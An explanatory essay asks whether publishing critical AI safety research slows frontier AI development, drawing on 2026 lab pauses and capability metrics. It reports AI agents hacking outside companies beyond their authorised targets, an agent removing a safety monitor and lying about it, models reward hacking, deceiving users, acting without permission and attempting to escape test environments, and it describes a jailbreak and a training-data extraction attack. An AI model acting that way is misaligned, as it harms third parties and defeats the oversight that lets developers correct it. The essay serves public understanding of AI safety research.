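# Does publishing critical AI safety research slow frontier development?

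## What critical safety research is and how it might affect the speed of AI development

AI companies, government institutes, independent testers and academics look for ways AI models can go wrong, and they publish some of what they find. Critical safety research is the part of this published work that shows a named model, or the company behind it, to be less safe than it should be or than the company claimed. People who follow AI disagree about how publishing it affects the speed of development. Some expect it to slow the most advanced work everywhere. Others fear that it slows only the company candid enough to publish, or careful enough to respond, and so lets competitors take the lead. There are also arguments that it speeds development up, or that it changes the safeguards around models but not the speed of development.

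The dispute concerns frontier laboratories, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers inside it, to bring its outputs closer to what the developer wants. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's test results and risks. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, so it cannot later take the model back.

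### Who publishes it

A self-critical publication is critical safety research that a laboratory publishes about its own models or conduct. For example, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a GPT-6 Astra agent (a model working through a task on its own) had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

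Other findings come from outside evaluators, organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its risk claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a way for users to get round those safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI released the model and said it had dealt with the problem, although AISI had not been able to test the final configuration properly.

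A rival-critical publication is critical safety research by a laboratory or its staff about a competitor. If Google DeepMind researchers showed that an OpenAI model could disable its own monitoring, their paper would qualify. Ordinary professional disagreement doesn't count. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a common yardstick for AI progress, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported objections from Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's AI chief. They criticised the metric but didn't show that any model was unsafe. Criticism from insiders is also hard to classify. Helen Toner, for example, sat on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote a paper critical of the company.

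### Pace, direction and lead

"Slowing AI down" can mean several things. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists three: less progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe. It helps to distinguish the pace of development, which is how fast the capability of the best models rises, from its direction, which is what the effort goes into, such as new capabilities, safeguards or monitoring. A damaging finding might move fifty engineers from one of these areas to another without changing the pace much.

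Neither quantity is the same as the rate at which products come out. Obsolete's 2025 article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* pointed out that ChatGPT, which many people took for a sudden leap in late 2022, ran on technology that was nearly a year old. Capabilities can also grow without a public release. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model called Mythos, with strong abilities in cyberattack, which it had not released to the public. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. OpenAI said in November that AI had already made a meaningful contribution to the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. So a late release doesn't necessarily mean slower capability growth. It can still slow growth indirectly, and after a delay, because a model that nobody can buy earns no money for the next round of computing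 power.

The lead is the time a follower would need, at its present speed, to reach the leader's present capability. The lead between the top two laboratories was very small in late 2026. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a broad index of capability. The lead between countries is larger. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China at about seven months in April 2026.

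### Measuring pace

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale, and a model rates higher if it does well on the harder ones. A model's score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

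Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Any slowdown would have to show up against this background.

A slowdown caused by publishing safety research would be hard to see in the index. At a trend of 14 points a year, a three-month halt at every frontier laboratory would leave the index 3.5 points below trend, and a two-week halt would lower it by about half a point. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model at the start of September 2026 runs from 162 to 171, so one new model's score would not be enough to tell whether even the three-month halt had happened. Records also arrive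 in clumps. The top score rose by only 0.3 points between 7 August and 17 November 2025, then by nearly 5 more by 11 December. Someone checking in mid-November whether an autumn publication had slowed progress would have found a slowdown that was gone four weeks later.

There are deeper doubts about the ECI scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of an ECI interval depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, and suggests that the acceleration of 2024 may come partly from how the benchmarks measure capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). He wanted it to support pacing, the deliberate holding of capability growth to a rate that safety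 work can match. But Zvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI rose by 27 points. Perplexity tracks pre-training and misses most of what laboratories gain afterwards, including from step-by-step reasoning. A publication that slowed one stage of training could therefore show up in one measure but not the other.

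### Four claims about what publication does

The competing claims predict different things, which is what makes them testable at least in principle.

| Claim about publication | Laboratory criticised | Its rivals | Best models overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows the whole frontier | Slower | Slower | Improve more slowly |
| It slows only the laboratory criticised | Slower | Same speed or faster | Improve at much the same rate, perhaps under a new leader |
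| It speeds development up | Same speed or faster | Faster | Improve faster |
| It changes safeguards but not speed | Same speed, more safeguards | Same speed, perhaps with copied safeguards | Improve at the same rate |

The argument that critical safety research slows the whole field depends on the research persuading people that AI is dangerous. Grace argued that if the world came to see AI as heading towards serious danger, that view would "trickle into myriad decisions", including job choices, laboratory policies and national laws. She named compelling demonstrations of risk as one way to change people's minds. This works only if readers treat a failure in one company's model as evidence about every company's models. If they conclude instead that the company is careless, only that company faces pressure.

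Grace also reported the opposite worry, raised that year by the blogger Scott Alexander, that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful AI companies, so reckless ones will build advanced AI first. A company whose staff and managers care about safety will change its plans in response to a damaging finding, while one that does not care will carry on. Self-critical publication adds to this imbalance, because companies that never look for faults, or never report them, give the public nothing to react to.

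The argument that publication speeds up development starts from the poor separation between safety work and capability work. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander compared this to oil companies and environmental campaigners belonging to one happy "fossil fuel community". Capability spillover is the help that a safety publication gives to people building more capable models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that this method was first developed as a safety technique and also makes models more useful. Publishing can also help rivals more directly. Pachocki conceded that releasing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors more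 clearly where the company stood.

But the human-feedback example is a method for improving models, whereas critical safety research mostly reports faults. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 31 as work on improving human feedback and only 9 as safety evaluations, the category closest to critical safety research. They counted only papers, so their figures omit findings that companies released in other forms. Evidence of spillover from safety research in general may therefore be of little use for estimating spillover from critical safety research.

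The GPT-5.5 case seems to support the last claim, that safeguards change but speed does not. AISI found a flaw in the safeguards. After saying it had fixed the flaw, OpenAI released the model. The fix probably still slowed development at least slightly, because someone had to make it.

The same finding can affect the speed of development in more than one way. It might delay the criticised laboratory by a month this year and later help bring about a law that slows all laboratories. Grace complained that people in this debate tend to treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong, when the outcome depends on how strong each force is. This criticism applies to both hopes and fears about publication.

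### From a finding to a slower frontier

For a publication to slow the frontier, a chain of events has to hold from end to end.

1. Someone finds a fault. Often this is the laboratory itself, which has the fullest access to the model.
2. The finder publishes, in full, in part or late. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why companies hold safety research back, from commercial disadvantage and national security to not wanting the work of writing a paper.
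3. Someone reacts: managers, staff, customers, investors, a government, or another laboratory.
4. The reaction delays capability work. The most visible form is a pause, a temporary stop to some stated part of training, testing or deployment, of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. Putting off a product launch does not count unless the work behind it slows as well.
5. Rivals respond. They may carry on as before, push harder to exploit the opening, slow down too, or copy the fix.

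The GPT-5.5 finding got as far as a reaction, and there is no sign that it delayed anything.

How much a delay at one laboratory slows the frontier depends on how far that laboratory is ahead of its rivals. Suppose the leader stops for three months while its nearest rival, one month behind, continues at the same speed. The frontier stands still for one month, until the rival catches up, and then advances with the rival in front. If the rival is six months behind, the frontier is delayed by the full three months. A pause at a laboratory that is not the leader does not directly delay the frontier. With the top two companies level on the ECI, as they were in November 2026, a pause at only one of them would barely hold back the best available models unless the other paused too.

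### Two comparisons

Suppose a lab publishes a damaging finding and its next model is late. Showing that publication caused the delay requires comparing what happened with what would have happened in two other cases: if nobody had made the finding, and if the lab had made it but kept it private.

A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a laboratory would reach a certain level of capability in ten months if it found no fault. If it found one and told nobody, it would take eleven months, because its engineers would still want to repair the fault. If it published the finding, it would take eleven and a half. Finding the fault therefore adds a month, and publishing adds two weeks. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute all six weeks of delay to publication, which is three times its real effect.

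In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI said that the configuration it launched already blocked the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified. This suggests that OpenAI fixed them because AISI had told the company about them, before the public could react. Publication told everyone else about the jailbreaks and that AISI had not been able to check the fix.

Nobody can observe how AI development would have gone under either alternative. Comparing the months before and after a publication is unreliable because damaging findings tend to appear around the same time as more capable models and accidents, both of which could change a laboratory's plans whether or not anyone published. A steady rise in the ECI also proves little. A rise of 14 points a year is consistent with critical research having had no effect, but also with it having slowed a rise that would otherwise have been 16 points a year.

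The invented numbers are based on the assumption that the laboratory makes the same finding whether it publishes or keeps quiet. But a company that expects to have to publish whatever it discovers might test less, to have less to report, or might fix more before training goes far. Where that happens, the comparison has to be between a rule of publishing and a rule of keeping quiet, not just between one publication and one act of silence.

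## How a damaging finding can slow the laboratory that made it

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their models behaved dangerously. A laboratory can do this without publishing anything. A test or an accident reveals a fault, managers decide what to stop, staff and computing power move to repairs, and the work restarts once it meets some condition. Publication can add to the slowdown at any of these stages. In the 2026 cases it seems to have mattered most at the start, because a laboratory learned from it that there was something to look for.

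### How a pause works

The summer's pauses began with an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

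OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted. Hugging Face caught it and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. Anthropic took longer to notice its own failures. Its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, the first time in April. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that this had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic later admitted that it had found no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) in its audits before release.

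Some outside testers also have too little time to find faults. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, they said they sometimes got days with a model instead of weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should test earlier because a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. How much a fault slows development depends partly on when it is found. A fault found during training can interrupt training, while one found just before release may only delay the release.

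Managers then decide what to stop, and a "pause in training" rarely covers all training. The fullest account of such a decision is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped every job in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and let each restart when it was safe enough. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

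OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI stopped the Astra jobs that did not meet its new security requirements, and a significant number of them were still on hold on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

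How long a halt delays the next model depends on what other work has to finish first. If the model needs another four weeks of pre-training before its reinforcement learning can begin, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on other models might not delay it at all. But the same halt in the middle of its own reinforcement learning could make it two weeks late. Outsiders don't have the laboratories' schedules, so they can't tell from the length of a pause how much progress was lost.

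How much a laboratory slows also depends on which staff it moves. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from April, and that its product teams had stopped developing most new features. That would have delayed products without slowing capability growth much. But some researchers also left pre-training and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, which comes closer to slowing the development of the models themselves.

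Repairs can also keep using computing power after they are installed. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) that it monitored. If that inference took a quarter of a laboratory's computing power (an invented figure), monitoring would take another 5% of the total. Over a year, that equals what the whole laboratory uses in 18 days, so a permanent safeguard could slow the laboratory more than the two-week pause in which engineers installed it.

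Paused work restarts when it meets a condition, which the laboratory usually sets for itself. Anthropic gave each reassigned team strict criteria to meet before it could return to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments before other work, so for a while the pause changed the direction of its research as well as the pace. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

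### The pauses, delays and cancellations of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, sometimes months after the event.

| Finding | Decision | Publication | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic sees Mythos Preview gaming its training rewards | Undo the latest training | Post of 31 August | Nothing for long; Anthropic discarded three days of training | Training, from an earlier saved version | Three days lost |
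| Early 2026: Anthropic finds that Mythos is very good at cyberattack | Withhold it from the public | 7 April | General release | Internal use | February to June |
| By April: Anthropic's training environments contain more faults than reviewers can handle | Freeze changes and rebuild the system | Post of 31 August | New and altered environments | Testing and repair of existing ones | About a month |
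| April: Anthropic judges that its exposure to attack is outgrowing its defences | Move staff to security | Post of 31 August | Most new product features, some research | Work outside the reassigned teams | Until early summer for most teams |
| July: OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face and four other services | Restrict, then pause, parts of training | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July and 18 August; technical reports, 26 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
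| 7 August: OpenAI concludes that Astra may be Critical | Stop Astra work below a new security standard | August | Many Astra training and testing jobs | Astra jobs that met the standard | Partly still on hold on 18 August; released 3 September |
| Late July and August: Anthropic learns that Claude models broke into real systems | Halt risky tests and training environments | Incidents, 30 July; pauses, 31 August | Cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks; some environments longer |
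| 20 September (most accounts): an OpenAI agent gains limited internet access | Pause work on the most capable models | By 25 September | Training, testing and tool use | Security tests using agents | 11 days, to 1 October |
| September: OpenAI finds GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor | Cancel the October release | 28 September | Release of that version | Plans to train the same base model further | Permanent for that version |
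| Autumn: Anthropic wants better security and alignment for its next model | Delay pre-training | Share prospectus, 26 October; essay, 30 November | Pre-training of the next model | Smaller-scale research, product releases | At least six weeks, to January |

Two of these decisions were mainly about products. The Next Web reported that in April Anthropic declared Mythos too powerful for public release. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that holding the model back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company gave up months in which it could have sold customers a better model than its rivals did, though it could still use Mythos itself.

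The other was GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Zvi, reported that this version was not always honest with users about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, so it lost a product and some training but kept the most expensive part of the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company's own researchers found the fault before release, and the newspaper reported the decision afterwards, so no publication could have prompted it.

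### Did publication cause OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI announced its two-week August pause on 18 August. It described the pause in the past tense, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. The technical reports on the Hugging Face incident, from OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, appeared on 26 August, so nothing outsiders learned from them can have caused the pause.

The prospect of the reports might have slowed OpenAI. It had brought in Redwood after the breach, and in its announcement it promised a technical report of its own. Managers who know that an embarrassing account is coming have a reason to act first, so that the account includes their response. The order of dates can't rule this out, because people can react to a report they expect before it is published.

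Hugging Face's public disclosure of the intrusion came before the pause, but a private message would have left OpenAI with the same agents to contain and the same weaknesses to fix. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions as soon as it understood what had happened, which suggests that private knowledge was enough for at least part of the response. If Hugging Face had told nobody, OpenAI might have found the problem much later or not at all.

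Some people in the industry credited the pauses to a different publication, "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quoted Roon, a popular AI commentator on X, who called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter. OpenAI's announcement named the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities as the causes and did not mention the letter. Companies don't always give their full reasons, and the letter may have made a pause easier to defend inside the company. But the incident had prompted both the letter and the repairs, so they could easily have happened together without one causing the other.

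September is a better test because the accounts disagree on the date of the triggering incident, which determines how long OpenAI took to stop training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dated it to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI knew of the problem for more than two weeks before it stopped. The Press Trust of India dated it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. The later date is more likely, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

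The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The disclosure, or the reaction OpenAI expected to it, could instead have caused the pause. But if the pause lasted 11 days, it started several days before the public heard about it on 25 September. That makes the internal incident the more likely cause, though embarrassment over the government websites may have affected how widely OpenAI extended the pause or how it presented it.

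OpenAI resumed frontier training three weeks before it disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its own research systems and had fixed what they found.

### When another laboratory's disclosure starts the search

The best evidence that publication can slow a laboratory is the effect of OpenAI's publication on Anthropic. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had hacked three organisations. It then halted cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, reinforcement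 learning in its higher-risk environments.

Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the investigation. The company had missed the earliest of the three intrusions for about three months, so it might well have continued training through August if OpenAI had not disclosed anything. Part of the pause had another cause, however, which was AISI's report on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic could have halted some work over that report alone.

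Anthropic was slower to disclose the pause than the incidents. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had already resumed most of it, so the pause was probably under way when it made the claim. Anyone relying on public statements in mid-August would have been wrong about which laboratory had slowed down.

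Journalists can also prompt a disclosure. According to KTVU, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May.

A disclosure does less to slow a laboratory when the problem is already over. On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report that raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to another admission in the report, that for eleven months filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats. The gap had ended in April, four months before the report, so the disclosure could not make Anthropic close it.

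### Slowing down before anyone outside knew

Anthropic's decisions in the first half of 2026 give some idea of how a laboratory responds to a fault it keeps to itself. In February, its staff noticed that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, or finding ways to score well in training without doing the task. The model had started writing notes to an imagined reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to win a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and fixed the environments that had taught the model these habits.

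In April the company went further and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. It had been building them faster than it could check them, and it had discovered that some runs trained on the model's written reasoning by accident, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and put those back only after repairing them. It also began moving product engineers to security that month. All of this came before the July incidents became public.

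Anthropic had its own reasons to keep its models from learning to cheat, since a model that cheats is also a worse product. In a later experiment, its staff trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, which the company's released models did not do to the same degree. A laboratory that knows about a result like that has a reason to fix its training even if nobody else hears of it.

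Outsiders know about these cases only because Anthropic later chose to describe them, in a post responding to criticism of its July incidents. Laboratories have less reason to describe times when they found a fault and carried on. The cases therefore show that private findings can slow a laboratory, but not how often this happens.

### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement appeared in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay mostly about proposals for legislation. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights before it trained a more capable model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That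 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The essay can't have caused the delay either. As Tech Trenches pointed out, Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business. Although no single incident prompted the decision, pressure from the summer's incidents and the open letter might have influenced it.

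This delay could affect capability more directly than the earlier ones, because pre-training comes first and a late start can push back everything after it. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These people had been working on the models themselves, unlike most of the product engineers who moved in April.

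At a rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-week delay would set the frontier back by roughly 1.6 points at most. This assumes that the whole delay carries through and that no other laboratory fills the gap. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explained that Anthropic expected to make up some of the lost time because its smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected to recover only part of it, and said that the delay would grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

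Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was speeding up at the time. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR did its review between 12 August and 29 October, which overlapped with the summer pause. The pauses did not cancel this acceleration, although it might have been greater without them. At twice the previous year's speed, a six-week delay would also mean losing as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks the year before.

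Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it delayed anything. Tech Trenches objected that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pre-training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would be presenting its normal schedule as a sacrifice. Another commenter replied that such a public claim would invite a whistleblower if it were false.

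### Public promises and outside checks

Publication might add to the effect of the finding itself, because a company that has said publicly when it will stop, or what it will fix before it restarts, may find it embarrassing or expensive to do otherwise.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits this idea, though the delay was short. The company had published its Preparedness Framework before it had a model at the Critical level, so outsiders could already read the rules for such a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally put Astra at that level and said that it required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said that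 Astra came from its largest training run so far. OpenAI also wrote the framework itself and was planning to revise it.

Anthropic's experience counts against the idea. In February 2026 it weakened its best-known public promise, to halt progress on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. The company took some criticism and carried on. Yet it slowed parts of its work in April, August and November, when the old promise no longer bound it. Dropping the promise therefore did the company little harm, and it did not need the promise to slow down.

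Promises are more credible when breaking them has legal consequences. A false statement in a share prospectus can lead to legal trouble, which is why even the sceptical Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something. Outsiders would have less reason to believe a blog post about the same delay.

Outside evaluators could make a restart harder by checking whether the repairs work. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report. The review may have led to better safeguards, but it gave the evaluators no power over when training resumed.

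Publication lets outsiders examine a company's claims about its repairs. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported results from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would exceed their instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how such tests related to the model's training. It added that an absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings. The correction matters to anyone who relies on the 0% figure, but it came too late to delay the release.

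Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, a standard that neither company's restarts met in 2026.

### Would catching an escape attempt be enough?

Two years before these incidents, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that even dramatic evidence would make a developer stop. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagined an AI company that catches its own model trying to escape. Some staff want to shut the model down. Their colleagues reply that the episode might be a fluke or an imitation of something in the training data, that the model is very useful, and that competitors are close behind.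 He suggested that one incident would not settle the argument, because people who were not worried beforehand could find an innocent explanation.

OpenAI had stronger evidence in 2026 than the company in Shlegeris's example. Its agents had harmed real companies, and there had been more than one incident. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It responded with a two-week pause and later an 11-day one, and it spent a good deal on security. These responses count against Shlegeris's argument if he meant that a developer would ignore such evidence completely.

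Damaging findings did not bring development at OpenAI or Anthropic to a lasting stop. OpenAI released a more capable model about six weeks after it announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In August, Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Both treated the behaviour as a fault they could fix while development continued.

The 2026 incidents only partly test Shlegeris's argument, which was about more threatening evidence. According to Nolan, Redwood described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as an attempt to get a high score, not as part of a longer-term scheme. Anthropic blamed its models' willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task, as well as motivated reasoning, in which the models held on to the belief that their surroundings were simulated. A developer can hope to reduce such behaviour with better training environments and closer monitoring.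 A model that secretly worked towards its own long-term goals would be harder to correct, because it might behave well whenever it expected a test.

OpenAI cancelled the frontier release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of misalignment, but this is limited evidence that a laboratory will act on a safety finding against its commercial interest. A model that deceives its users and ignores the limits of its task is a poor product, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel it. A better test would be how a laboratory handled a model that customers liked, whose fault was hard to repair, and that had not yet harmed anyone outside the laboratory.

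## What happens when a laboratory or its staff criticise a rival or their own company

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause in 2026 because they controlled the training that worried them. A company that finds a fault in a competitor's model can tell the competitor, tell the public or keep quiet, but the competitor decides whether to stop anything. So far, criticism from rivals and insiders has led to fixes and the release of overdue documents, and it played a part in one boardroom crisis, but there is no clear case of it delaying a frontier model.

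A laboratory also knows less about a rival's model than about its own. It can inspect its own model's weights and training data, and compare versions saved at different stages of training. It can normally only send text to a rival's model and read the answers, as a paying customer does. It may be able to show that the rival's model does something dangerous without knowing why, or whether the rival's unreleased models do it too. It also usually can't start testing until the model is on sale, so its findings come too late to interrupt that model's training.

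Readers have good reason to be suspicious of a laboratory's findings about a rival, because the laboratory gains if the rival loses customers. A company that ran twenty tests and published only the three on which its rival did worst could mislead readers even if every published number were correct. The rival can also point to this conflict of interest to dismiss an accurate finding as marketing. It can retaliate by publishing unflattering tests of the critic's models or closing the critic's account.

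Most of the harm from criticising a rival falls on the rival, which is an advantage over self-criticism. Published criticism from a rival can therefore put pressure on a company that never looks for its own faults. But if that company slows down in response, it loses ground to its critic.

### Giving the target time to repair

Security researchers have a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for reporting flaws in other people's products. The finder tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs and then publishes, even if the maker has not finished. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The delay gives the maker a chance to fix the flaw before attackers read about it, and the deadline stops the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely.

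Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, followed this routine with OpenAI in 2023. Their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, describes a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. The researchers wanted it to stop responding as a chatbot and simply continue text, as it had in pre-training, so they asked it to repeat the word "poem" for ever. It did so several hundred times and then produced other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from its pre-training data. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

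The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. Within about a week of publication, the news site 404 Media found that ChatGPT was responding to requests to repeat a word for ever with a warning about its terms of use. The researchers had pointed out that blocking one request doesn't remove the underlying weakness, because the passages are still stored in the model's weights. OpenAI also launched a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, during the 90 days, so knowing about the flaw did not stop it releasing products. Google DeepMind has not always been willing to publish such work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that it had blocked a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses for fear of appearing hostile.

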